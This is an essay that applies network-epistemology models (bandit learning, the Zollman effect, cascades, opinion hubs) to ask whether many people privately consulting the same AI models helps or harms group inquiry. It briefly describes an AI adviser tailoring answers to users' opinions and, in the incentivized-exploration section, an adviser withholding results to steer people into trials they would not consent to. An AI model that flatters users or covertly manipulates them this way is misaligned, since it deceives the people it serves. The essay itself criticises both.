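# Does widespread private AI advising help or harm collective inquiry?

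## The question and the ideas it needs

Private AI advising means asking an AI system a question in a conversation that nobody else sees. More than a billion people use such systems, and most of their conversations are with one of a handful of models. The question here is whether people who take advice this way get better or worse, as a group, at finding out what is true. This is separate from whether the advice is good for the person who receives it. The tools for studying the group question come mainly from network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe.

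Suppose three hundred clinicians treat the same illness and can prescribe either an old treatment or a new one. Nobody knows for certain which is better. Each clinician privately describes the patient to an AI, asks what to prescribe, and mostly follows the answer. Even if every answer is sensible given what anyone knows at the time, the group may do badly. If the AI leans towards the old treatment in nearly every conversation, hardly anyone tries the new one, so if the new one is better, the group may never find out. If the advice differs from clinician to clinician, both treatments get a trial, but what each clinician learns may not reach the others.

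The case is invented, but it is close to real practice. Between January 2024 and June 2026, more than 950,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, 271 million questions, according to a *JAMA* study summarized in *OpenEvidence* (2026) on the French-language site iamedicale.org. About a third of the questions (33.1%) concerned treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% fell outside the doctor's own field, where doctors are least able to check the answers. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, and three of its authors work for the company.

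### Unseen, tailored and shared

Collective inquiry is a group's effort to find the true or best answer to a question through its members' tests, judgements and exchanges. Nobody has to organize it. Every prescription in the example is a small test, even if the clinician does not think of it as one. A private AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults in a conversation other inquirers do not see.

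Private AI advice is unseen by others, tailored to the person asking, and very often given to everyone by the same model. Each of these features existed before AI. A textbook gives the same advice to a whole profession, but everyone can read and dispute it, and it is not tailored to the reader. A senior colleague can give tailored advice in private, but to a dozen people at most. An AI adviser can give private, tailored advice to as many people as a textbook reaches.

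People can use AI advice without others noticing. The Miami Herald reported that executives at the Mount Sinai health system learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors regularly used OpenEvidence in a meeting with the company's leaders. Patients' use of AI can be similarly hidden from their doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 29% had never had a patient tell them so.

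An adviser may tailor its answer to the user's problem, for example by taking account of a patient's age and failing kidneys. It may also tailor the answer to the user's opinions, finding merit in whichever treatment the clinician already favours. The two can be hard to tell apart from inside the conversation. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe developers' work to make models remember a user's history and preferences over long periods. Such memory can be used for either kind of tailoring.

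Many people can share the same AI adviser. About 65% of US doctors used OpenEvidence in April, according to an NBC News report relayed by Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A forum post, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, describes the general worry that each conversation may feel special, but the same models are behind all of them. If the adviser is wrong about something, many people can be wrong in the same direction at once, which is called correlated error.

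### How many people ask, and for what

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In November 2026 Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI sorts messages into "asking", where the user seeks information or clarification, "doing", where the user wants a task performed, and "expressing". Asking is the largest category outside work.

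Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured a narrower class, requests for personal advice, in a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's assistant Claude from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they themselves should do, most often about health or work. This figure underestimates advising in the broad sense because it excludes questions that seek objective information. It would also exclude many of the clinicians, whose questions are professional.

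Only 22% of the people who sought guidance mentioned turning to anyone or anything else for support. This is weak evidence of isolation, since people may not mention everyone they have talked to. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked otherwise. Whom they would have asked matters a great deal for collective inquiry, because a clinician who consults Claude loses a link to another inquirer only if they would otherwise have asked a colleague.

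### Who learns from whom

In this field, a network is a map of who learns from whom. Each person is a node, and a link between two nodes means those two people see each other's opinions or results. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In a ring, each person is linked to two neighbours. In a star, one person is linked to all the others, who are not linked to each other.

A shared AI adviser resembles the centre of a star network, except that it can send something different down every link, and nobody at the edge sees what the others received. Influence along each link is also unequal. The forum post on the shared consultant observes that when two people disagree, both can move towards each other, whereas a user can do little to shift the model, so most of the change is in the user's view. A user may persuade the AI within one conversation, but that change will not carry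 over to the next clinician's conversation, at least until the developer retrains the model.

A centre like this could be good or bad for the group. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of network epistemology, Zollman finds no general answer even to the simpler question of whether more links help, because it depends on what the group is trying to learn. Sometimes the members already hold all the relevant information between them and only need to pool it. In the standard models of pooling, people count a well-connected member's opinion repeatedly, so evenly connected groups tend to come closer to the truth. The exception is a group whose best-connected members are also its most reliable, and a good AI adviser might well be reliable enough to justify its central place. But the clinicians' problem is a search for an answer that nobody has yet.

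### Trying what looks best, or testing the alternative

The usual model for this sort of search is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. It has two options with uncertain payoffs, and people learn about an option only when somebody tries it. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best now, while exploring means trying the other one to learn more about it.

For example, suppose the old treatment is known to help 50% of patients, while the new one helps either 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. A clinician's degree of belief is how likely they think it is that the new treatment is better, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a typical clinician's degree of belief is 0.4. The new treatment's expected success rate is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, slightly below the old one's, so a clinician who thinks only of the next patient will prescribe the old one.

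Updating means changing that number when evidence comes in. Suppose a bolder colleague tries the new treatment on ten patients and seven recover. Each recovery is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is the good one, and each failure one and a half times as likely if it is the bad one. By Bayes' rule the odds that it is the better treatment become

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{7}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{3}\approx 3.4$$

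or a degree of belief of about 0.77. Everyone who sees these results and reasons this way will now switch to the new treatment. Had only three of the ten recovered, belief would have dropped to about 0.12. A treatment that really helps 60% of patients has a start that bad, or worse, about one time in twenty. If everybody sees the bad start and gives up, no further evidence about the new treatment will arrive to correct them, and the group has reached premature consensus: agreement on an inferior answer before the better one has had enough of a test.

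Somebody who keeps testing protects a group against this, but individual and collective interests in testing differ. Suppose a hundred patients are enough to settle the matter, and each clinician sees ten such patients a year. Testing the new treatment on a hundred patients loses two recoveries on average, since its expected rate is two points lower. If it proves better, the three hundred clinicians treat 3,000 patients a year at a rate ten points higher, which gives 300 extra recoveries. The chance of this is 0.4, so the expected gain is 120 recoveries a year, against a one-time loss of two. A single clinician's share of that gain is 0.4 recoveries a year. A clinician working alone would need ten years to run the test and another five to make up for the two lost recoveries.

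Economists call something like this a public good, in which one person contributes and everybody benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Zollman applies the term to exploration and draws the usual conclusion, that individuals may do too little of it. (In the example, the clinician's patients bear the risk, which is one reason medicine has formal trials with rules about consent.) Everybody benefits only if the results are shared. If a clinician tries the new treatment at an AI's suggestion and reports the outcome only to the AI, the patients have taken the risk but the other 299 clinicians learn nothing from it.

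### Three ways it can go, and how to score them

One possible result is useful variety. Some clinicians prescribe the old treatment and others the new for long enough to test both fairly. The results circulate, and then nearly everyone settles on the better treatment.

Another is homogenization, a loss of variety across people in beliefs, methods or ideas. The clinicians all come to prescribe the same treatment for the same reasons. This is harmless if they have already tested both treatments and picked the better one, but it does harm if it happens early, because they stop testing.

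Fragmentation is a lasting split into people or groups whose beliefs no longer respond to one another's evidence. For example, half the clinicians might be convinced the old treatment is better and half the new, with neither half paying attention to how the other's patients do. At any one moment, this may look just like useful variety, because both treatments are in use. An observer can tell the two apart only over time, by whether people change their minds when results come in.

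To compare groups, modellers run the same situation many times and measure how often the group ends up with the right answer and how long it takes. They can also measure how accurate the individual members are. These measures don't rise and fall together.

A model from economics called the information cascade, which Zollman explains with a bag of marbles, shows members improving while the group gets worse. The bag holds mostly red marbles or mostly blue ones. People draw from it in private and then announce in turn which colour they think is in the majority, each having heard the earlier announcements. To put simple numbers on it, let two-thirds of the marbles be of the majority colour, and let each person draw one marble, put it back, and trust that draw if the evidence is otherwise even. Someone who listens to nobody is right two times in three. Now suppose the first two people both say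 red. The third has drawn blue, but two reds outweigh one blue, so the third says red as well. The fourth knows that the third would have said red in any case, learns nothing from it, and is in exactly the same position. From there on everyone says red. The group locks on to whichever colour first gets two announcements ahead, and the chance that this is the true one is

$$\frac{(2/3)^2}{(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2}=\frac{4}{5}$$

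Listening to others raises almost every member's accuracy from 67% to about 80%. But if three hundred people had each announced only their own draw, the majority would almost always have been right. The group falls short of this even though nobody is biased or careless. Zollman reports that laboratory experiments with paid subjects largely confirm the prediction for groups. The prediction is less accurate for individuals, because some stick with their own draw when the model predicts they will follow the crowd, which gives new information to the people who come after them.

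Arrangements that preserve variety in a group also delay agreement. In some models, a sparsely connected group reaches the true answer more often than a fully connected one, but later (the Zollman effect). Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem. When one treatment is far better than the other, people find it with or without variety. When the two are close, the clinicians can compare the expected losses from error and delay. Suppose a fast group settles at once and is right 80% of the time, while a slow group splits its patients evenly between the treatments for two years and is then right 95% of the time. With 3,000 patients a year and a ten-point difference in recovery rates, the fast group loses an average of 60 recoveries a year for as long as the treatments are in use. The slow group loses 300 over the first two years and an average of 15 a year after that. Their total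 losses are equal at the end of the sixth year. If a third treatment replaces both in the fourth year, the fast group will have lost fewer recoveries on average, even though it was more likely to choose the wrong treatment.

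## Why a group with fewer connections can reach better answers

The Zollman effect is the finding that some groups are more accurate when their members have fewer connections. It is based on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 to study how people learn from their neighbours. The model is simple enough to work through by hand. In 2007, Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* applied it to scientists, and much of the later debate is about how far his result extends.

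### The bandit model

There are two options. Option A, the old treatment, succeeds with a chance of 0.5, and everyone knows this. Option B, the new one, succeeds with a chance of either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, and nobody knows which. The simulated inquirers, called agents, are the nodes of a network. Each starts with some degree of belief that B is the better option, and every round then goes as follows:

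1. Each agent picks B if its degree of belief is above 0.5 and A if it is below, and tries that option a fixed number of times.
2. Each agent sees its own results and its neighbours' results, but nobody else's.
3. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule on everything it has seen.

Suppose an agent and its neighbours record s successes and f failures with B in one round. Updating multiplies the agent's odds that B is better by

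$$\left(\frac{0.5+e}{0.5-e}\right)^{s-f}$$

so only the surplus of successes over failures counts. Trials of A change nothing, because A succeeds half the time whether B is good or bad. An agent that has gone over to A therefore gives its neighbours no news about B, and once every agent has done so, learning stops for good.

A group cannot get stuck on B in the same way. If it wrongly favours B, it keeps trying B until repeated failures change the agents' minds. Zollman notes that when A is better, the group always finds out eventually, and its connections affect only how long that takes.

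The agents never try an option they think is inferior just to learn about it. This is a strong assumption about people, though the clinicians' public-good problem gives some reason for it.

### Eight clinicians and a run of bad luck

In this example, eight clinicians, numbered 1 to 8, each believe with probability 0.6 that B is better. The value of e is 0.05, and each clinician treats ten patients a round. B is in fact better and helps 55% of patients, but the first round goes badly. Clinicians 1, 2 and 3 see four recoveries each, and the others see five each, for a total of 37 among 80 patients. Such luck is not especially rare, since a treatment with a 55% success rate produces 38 or fewer recoveries in 80 patients about 11% of the time.

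Four successes and six failures multiply the odds by (0.45/0.55)², which is 81/121 or about 0.67. Five and five leave them unchanged. If all eight clinicians see all the results, each ends up with odds of

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\frac{81}{121}\right)^{3}\approx 0.45$$

or a degree of belief of 0.31. All eight switch to A, and nobody prescribes B again.

Now put the same clinicians in a ring, with clinician 8 next to clinician 1. Clinician 2 sees all three bad batches and falls to 0.31. Clinicians 1 and 3 see two bad batches each and fall to 0.40. Clinicians 4 and 8 see one and end at 0.501, only just in favour of B, while 5, 6 and 7 see none and stay at 0.60. Five of the eight therefore keep prescribing B. Suppose that from here on every ten patients who get B yield six recoveries, which is slightly better than its average. Beliefs then develop like this:

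| Degree of belief that B is better | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: clinician 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.501 |
| Ring: clinicians 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.69 |
| Ring: clinicians 4 and 8 | 0.501 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Ring: clinicians 5, 6 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Complete network: all eight | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In round 2, clinicians 1 and 3 each see one good batch from the neighbour who is still testing B, and they return to B. Clinician 2 sees nothing new because both neighbours are using A, and returns to B in round 3.

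Nobody in the complete network reasons badly, since anyone who has seen all 80 patients ought to have a degree of belief of 0.31. Clinicians 5, 6 and 7 on the ring are too confident given what the group has observed, but only because they haven't heard about the bad batches. As a result, they keep using B until better data come in. If B had been the worse treatment, the same ignorance would have kept patients on it for longer.

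### What the simulations found

Zollman ran the model 10,000 times for each of several small groups, with B as the better option and random starting beliefs. He compared the ring, the complete network and the wheel, which is a ring plus one member linked to everyone. The ring settled on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network settled fastest and the ring slowest.

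He included the wheel because of a theorem by Bala and Goyal. They proved that agents on an endless line, each seeing only the agents on either side, are certain to reach the truth if their starting beliefs meet some mild conditions. But if everybody can also see the results of a small "royal family", they are no longer certain to reach it, because one misleading run of results in the family can turn the whole population away from the truth at once.

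Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six agents to test whether a hub's central position reduces accuracy. The best predictor of accuracy was density, the share of possible links that actually exist, and less dense networks tended to be more accurate. How unequally the links were spread made no difference. In this model, then, a hub reduces accuracy by adding links, and a complete network, which has no hub, does worse than the wheel.

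Zollman also looked at how groups abandon B, the better option. After disappointing results with B, about four times as many agents changed their choice in a complete six-agent network as in the most accurate one. When only one agent was still trying B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

However, greater accuracy took longer. Every six-agent network found the better option between 80% and 90% of the time, but the average number of rounds needed ranged from a few hundred to more than a thousand.

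### Variety that lasts too long

Modellers call the useful kind of variety "transient diversity". It gives way to agreement after a fair test. In a second version of the model, from 2010, Zollman showed how variety can last too long.

The agents in this version are unsure about both options, which succeed with chances of 0.5 and 0.499. In the basic set-up, each agent's starting opinion carries the weight of at most eight imaginary trials per option. With 1,000 real trials a round, the first results easily outweigh it. The ring again does best and the complete network worst.

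Zollman then made the agents more stubborn by increasing the weight of their starting opinions. A stubborn agent will not drop an option after one bad batch, however many colleagues report it, so stubbornness protects a group much as missing links do. In groups of seven, once a starting opinion could weigh as much as about 6,000 trials, the ring, the wheel and the complete network were about equally reliable. With still more stubborn agents, the complete network did best by a wide margin. The sparser groups got worse, mostly because many had not agreed on either option after 10,000 rounds. Their members had strong opinions and saw too little evidence to change them.

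### Only hard problems show the effect

In 2007 Zollman wrote that the ring would beat the wheel, and the wheel would beat the complete network, whatever the difference in payoff between the two options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by running the model at least 10,000 times at each of a much wider range of settings. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501, a tenth of a percentage point above A's. Rosenstock and colleagues raised it in steps up to 0.7 and tried groups of 4 to 100 agents.

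With ten agents each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B's rate was 0.51, and there was no detectable advantage at 0.525. The complete network was not more accurate than the ring in any setting tested, so the ring may still have an advantage too small for the simulations to detect.

The ring loses its advantage when B is clearly better than A, because misleading results become rare. A group abandons B only if such results persuade every agent. When ten agents each try B 1,000 times, the random error in their combined success rate is about half a percentage point. If B's true rate is 0.501, its advantage over A is only a fifth of that error, and B will look worse than A in about 42% of such rounds. If the true rate is 0.525, the advantage is five times the error, and B will practically never look worse. The complete network can then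 share all its results with almost no risk of abandoning B, and the ring only slows the group down.

Larger groups also collect more data per round, which weakens the effect, while smaller batches strengthen it. With 100 agents and B at 0.501, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring reached the right answer in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

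It is hard to think of a practical problem where that trade-off would be worthwhile. With 1,000 trials a round, an agent who uses A instead of B loses one success per round. If only a tenth of the ring's members use A during its 1,957 extra rounds, the ring loses about 19,600 successes. The complete network's 0.88% risk of getting stuck on A means an expected loss of 0.88 successes a round, so the ring would need about 22,000 further rounds to make up its loss.

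The effect therefore arises when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and the evidence arrives in small batches. Rosenstock and colleagues find it unintuitive that a group would do well to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. They prefer remedies that let everyone use all the evidence, such as requiring stronger proof before anyone drops an option.

A problem can also be hard because few people are testing. If all three hundred clinicians in the first example tried the new treatment on ten patients each and pooled the results, the random error across 3,000 patients would be about 0.9 percentage points, easily small enough to detect a difference of ten points. But their typical degree of belief is 0.4, so hardly any of them would try it, and the few who did would produce the kind of small, erratic samples that mislead a group.

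### When agents explore on their own

The bandit agents abandon B as soon as it looks worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, studied agents who still occasionally try the option that looks worse. Each agent usually chooses the option with the better average results so far, based on its own experience and its neighbours', but with a small probability, ε, it tries the other one.

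Each group had eight agents, connected in either a ring or a complete network. The worse option always had a payoff of zero. The better option's payoffs averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 9, so individual trials often came out well below zero. Kummerfeld and Zollman scored the groups by their average payoff over all rounds, rather than by how often they ended up with the right answer.

When ε was low, agents in the ring earned more than those in the complete network, but as ε rose, the complete network overtook the ring. Agents who keep exploring go on producing evidence about the better option even when everyone thinks it is worse, so the group cannot get stuck on the worse one. Sharing results with everyone then no longer carries that risk, and it still lets everyone hear of a good option sooner.

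This reversal also occurs only on hard problems. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with ε at 0.05, where the ring did better, and at 0.35, where the complete network did better. Each agent tried its chosen option 50 times a round, and with Kummerfeld and Zollman's payoffs, the average of 50 trials of the better option falls below zero about 22% of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the mean payoff or reduced the spread, both advantages shrank.

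Whether fewer links are better depends on whether people keep trying options that look bad. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that encouraging this kind of exploration, through unpopular and risky work, would sometimes improve scientific results.

### Larger groups with limited time

Most of these simulations run until the group has settled. Real groups often have to act sooner, and then very sparse networks have a different problem. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) used Zollman's 2010 version, with success rates of 0.50 and 0.49 for the two options and one trial per agent per round. They counted how many agents favoured the better option after 2,000 rounds, varying the group's size from 3 to 96 and, separately, the density of its network.

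In groups of up to eight, agents were more accurate when they had fewer links, as Zollman had found. In groups of twelve or more, accuracy was highest when about 35% of the possible links existed, and lower with either more or fewer. After 10,000 rounds, groups of up to twelve did best with the fewest links, and larger groups did best with closer to 20% of the possible links.

The sparsest large groups did badly because their members saw too little evidence. An agent with two neighbours sees 6,000 trials in 2,000 rounds. If these are evenly split between the options, the random error in the observed difference is about 1.3 percentage points, while the true difference is 1 point. Many agents in such a group will still be wrong after the last round, even if the group as a whole has plenty of evidence.

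Jonard and colleagues also found that two groups with the same average accuracy can carry very different risks. In groups of 48, about 80% of agents were right on average both at the lowest density and at a density of 78%. At the lowest density, roughly that share was right in every run. At the high density, everyone was right in about three runs out of four, and everyone was wrong in the rest. If a profession were choosing a treatment, a minority of patients would certainly be treated badly in the first case, while in the second there would be about a one-in-four chance that every patient would be.

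Their best results came from dividing 96 agents into close-knit clusters of 12, 16 or 24 and redirecting about a tenth of the links at random, so that some ran between clusters. Each cluster could reach its own conclusion, and the few outside links could correct a cluster that had gone wrong.

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) models how populations accumulate inventions. In this model too, the average payoff peaks at an intermediate number of neighbours, though the most advanced level the population reaches keeps rising as links are added.

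### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by giving problems to people connected in networks. The problems usually involve searching among many possible answers instead of choosing between two, so the experiments test the general idea that limited contact preserves useful variety, not the bandit model itself.

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers. Each guess earned a score that the guesser's neighbours in the network could also see. Members of a group tended to converge on similar answers even when an equally good alternative existed, so copying reduced variety. Rosenstock and colleagues read the experiments as suggesting that less connected groups did better when the search was harder, as the models predict.

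Mason and Watts reported a larger comparison in 2012, but reviewers disagree about what it shows. Zollman's survey lists it among the experiments in which limiting information can sometimes help, while Jonard and colleagues call it inconclusive. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) give the most specific account in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They report that Mason and Watts tested eight networks and that the efficient ones, which spread information quickly, outperformed the inefficient ones. If this account is right, the experiment is evidence against the benefit of sparse connections, and Zollman's listing is hard to justify.

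Barkoczi and Galesic investigated why this result contradicted an earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman, in which a network with only local links outperformed a fully connected one in the long run. They simulated ten networks and found that either result could occur, depending on the rule agents used to learn from one another. An experiment that compares networks without observing how people copy may therefore find opposite effects in different tasks.

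The review *Collective minds* describes a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six people tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, with the higher levels building on the lower. Groups that worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout.

Variety has an extra use in an invention task. In the bandit model only one option is right, so keeping the other in play protects the group in case it favors the wrong one. In an invention task, two pairs can make different useful discoveries, and someone who moves between them can combine the two. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, gives a possible natural example. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional contact, use 32 medicinal plants,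 but no individual knew all of them. This observation of one society cannot show that the BaYaka would know fewer plants if the camps mixed more.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, studied a task closer to professional work. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to complex statistical modelling problems, and they varied how efficiently information spread through each group's network. Participants adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions.

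The experiments give some support to partial connection on difficult problems, though Mason and Watts is a serious exception. The timing of copying may explain part of the disagreement. In *Copy or collaborate?*, a 2025 simulation, a fully connected group outperformed a group arranged in a line if its members spent at least the first of ten rounds working on the problem together before copying the best answer. The fully connected group did worse when copying began too early. People in a dense network might therefore get variety first and quick agreement later if they delay copying, without losing any links.

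The experimental groups were also small compared with the number of people who use AI advisers. Zollman points out that researchers can rearrange the network among five or ten people in a laboratory, but would find this difficult with a thousand or ten thousand. Most of the evidence about network density in groups that large comes from simulations.

### From the models to real groups

A simulation can prove that a result follows from its assumptions, but not that a real group satisfies them. Rosenstock and colleagues describe Zollman's model as a "how-potentially" story, meaning that it identifies something that might happen in real communities and is worth investigating. They do not think anyone knows which real communities correspond to which models. Since many plausible settings show no benefit from fewer links, they conclude that people should be somewhat less confident that the effect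 is important in practice.

They are more confident in two other findings. The first is that transient diversity helps in all the models they discuss, whether it comes from sparse links, stubbornness or exploration. The second is that the shape of the network matters mainly when the problem is hard. A finding that holds under many different assumptions is more likely to hold in a group whose workings nobody has measured.

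Under some other assumptions, more connected groups do better. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one such model, by Holman and Bruner, in which some agents are biased and only try to persuade the others. A profession that hears from drug companies as well as from honest colleagues may resemble that model more than Zollman's.

There is also no clear historical example of the effect. In 2010 Zollman proposed peptic ulcer disease as one. The gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had reported in 1954, after studying stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, that no bacteria lived there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. For decades afterwards most researchers treated excess acid as the cause of ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established that a bacterium was mainly responsible. Zollman suggested that if fewer people had known of Palmer's result, more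 of them might have kept working on the bacterial hypothesis. But the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper suggests that researchers had already abandoned that hypothesis. If so, the paper's wide readership did not cause the error.

Another difficulty in applying the bandit model to private AI advice is that neighbours in the model exchange results, while an AI gives recommendations. A clinician on the ring learns that six of a colleague's ten patients recovered, and can weigh this against other evidence. Replacing colleagues with an AI is therefore different from moving from a complete network to a ring, where neighbours still share results.

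Suppose the eight clinicians stop comparing notes, and each discusses only their own patients with an AI that passes nothing on and has no view of its own about the two treatments. After the bad first round, clinicians 1, 2 and 3 are at 0.501 and the others are still at 0.60, so all eight keep prescribing B. At this point isolation looks even better than the ring. But any of the first three would give up B if four or fewer of their next ten patients recovered, and each has about a 26% chance of seeing that even though B is the better treatment. On the ring, a neighbour's good results can bring such a clinician back to B. Nothing can do so in isolation, so the group may end up permanently divided between clinicians who were lucky with B and clinicians who were not.

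## What happens when many people consult the same adviser

An AI adviser can change a network in several ways. It may replace conversations between colleagues, which removes links. It may pass on everyone's results to anyone who asks, which gives people connected in a ring the information they would have in a complete network, without adding any human contacts. It may give everyone its own opinion, which makes it a hub that the whole group listens to. Or it may suggest an option that nobody in the group has tried. A real chatbot probably does some of each, but the effects are easier to work out separately.

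No published simulation seems to put a shared AI adviser into the bandit model, so the calculations below apply that model to a new case. The closest published work uses other models. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), simulated researchers search an NK landscape, a problem of N yes-or-no decisions in which the value of each depends on K others. The AI gives everyone who asks the computational methods of the community's best performer, whether or not those methods suit the asker's other choices. This uniform advice helped only under a narrow combination of conditions and did harm otherwise. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds a single AI to a model in which people average their opinions, and is mainly about what happens when the AI also learns from those people.

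### The eight clinicians with an adviser

The eight clinicians start out as before, each with a degree of belief of 0.6 that B is the better treatment, which it is. If the AI only replaces their colleagues and favors neither treatment, each clinician learns from their own patients alone. Such a clinician gives up B once failures outnumber successes by at least four at the end of a round, and has about a 37% chance of eventually doing so. On average, three of the eight end up using the worse treatment for good. Isolation almost always leaves the group split, since all eight give up B less than one time in two thousand and all eight keep it only about one time in forty.

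If the clinicians report their results to the AI and it gives everyone the total, they are in the same position as the complete network, where the unlucky first round made all eight drop B. Averaged over all possible runs of luck, a group that pools its results gives up B about 15% of the time. That is much better than 37% for the average clinician, but when the group makes this mistake, every clinician makes it. For a large profession, where full sharing reduces accuracy only slightly and saves a lot of time, an AI that faithfully passed on results might be the most useful kind of adviser.

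An AI that gives everyone the same opinion is more of a problem. Suppose that before any of the eight has treated a patient, the AI tells all of them which treatment it considers better, and that it is right about such questions 69% of the time. By Bayes' rule its verdict should multiply or divide a clinician's odds by 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2, which is as much as they would learn from ten patients of whom seven, or only three, recovered. If the verdict is for A, the odds on B become

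$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.31}{0.69}\approx 0.67$$

or a degree of belief of 0.40. All eight clinicians prescribe A, and B never gets a single trial.

Each clinician is right to follow this advice if only the next patient matters. Without the AI, they would all choose B and have a 60% chance of being right, given what they know. Following the AI raises that chance to 69%. But when B is the better treatment, the AI has a 31% chance of steering the whole group away from it at the start. This is twice the failure rate of the clinicians who pooled their results and had no adviser. For the group to find B as reliably as those clinicians, the AI would have to be right a little over 85% of the time.

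The harm here comes from sharing the adviser. If the clinicians had asked eight different advisers, each right 69% of the time and making mistakes independently, five or six of them would typically have heard that B was better. The chance of all eight hearing the opposite would have been less than one in ten thousand. Somebody would have tested B, and the others could have learned from the results.

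An AI's mistaken preference for A, the established option, is a more lasting error than a mistaken preference for B, because only the use of B produces new evidence. Some critics expect AI to prefer the established option. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, relay an argument by Felin and Holweg that an AI trained on everything known in the late 19th century would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo are optimistic about AI, but think that groups of differing AI agents would be better able than a single model to avoid this kind of mistake.

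### Recommending what nobody has tried

An adviser might also encourage exploration. Economists who study "incentivized exploration", the subject of *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), ask how a planner who can only make recommendations could get people to try an option that each would rather leave to others. According to Cohen and Mansour's *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018), the planner's main advantage is that it knows far more than the people it advises.

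*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) gives a small example, based on an earlier algorithm by Kremer and colleagues. There are two options, each with a fixed payoff that one trial reveals. Option 1's payoff is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Option 2's payoff is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. People arrive one at a time, and each wants the best payoff for themselves.

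The first person takes option 1. Suppose it pays 0.7. If the second person knew this, they would take option 1 too, since option 2 is worth only 0.4 on average. Everyone after them would do the same, and nobody would ever learn whether option 2 pays 1.

The adviser avoids this by keeping the result private. It recommends option 1 to the second person if the first trial paid at least 0.799, and otherwise recommends option 2. Someone who hears "option 2" can infer only that option 1 paid less than 0.799. The average of the amounts below 0.799 is 0.3995, just under 0.4, so following the recommendation makes sense.

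The adviser recommends option 2 to the third person if the second person tried it and got 1, or if nobody has tried it yet. The third person can't tell which is true, but people who hear this recommendation get about 0.77 on average from option 2 and 0.59 from option 1, so the third person follows it too. If the second person tried option 2 and got nothing, the adviser recommends option 1 to the third. By then people have tried both options, and the adviser can recommend the better one to everybody else.

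In this example, private advice helps the group in a way that openly shared results could not. But the second person gives up a sure 0.7 for something worth 0.4 on average, and would not have agreed to it had they known what the adviser knew. If the choice were between medical treatments, the adviser would be experimenting on patients without their consent. The adviser would also have to track outcomes across users and aim to benefit the group, rather than give each person the best answer to their own question.

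### Hubs and pooled judgement

So far the clinicians have had to search for an answer. A hub causes a different problem when people already hold the relevant information between them and only need to combine it. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) studied people who each start with an independent, imperfect estimate of some quantity and then repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of the estimates they hear. In a connected network, under a mild technical condition, everyone ends up with the same weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's influence is the weight their starting estimate has in that average.

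Golub and Jackson proved that a society of this kind gets arbitrarily close to the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Otherwise that member's error never averages out. When attention is mutual and people weigh all their sources equally, a member's influence is their number of links divided by the sum of everyone's link counts.

Suppose 100 people each give equal weight to their own opinion and an adviser's, while the adviser gives equal weight to all of them and to itself. Counting each member's link to themselves, the adviser has 101 links and everyone else has two, so the adviser's influence is 101/301, or about a third. With a million people it is still about a third. Having several advisers doesn't solve the problem, because Golub and Jackson's result also covers any small group that keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention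 as the society grows, however people divide that attention among its members. A handful of AI models with a billion users looks a lot like such a group.

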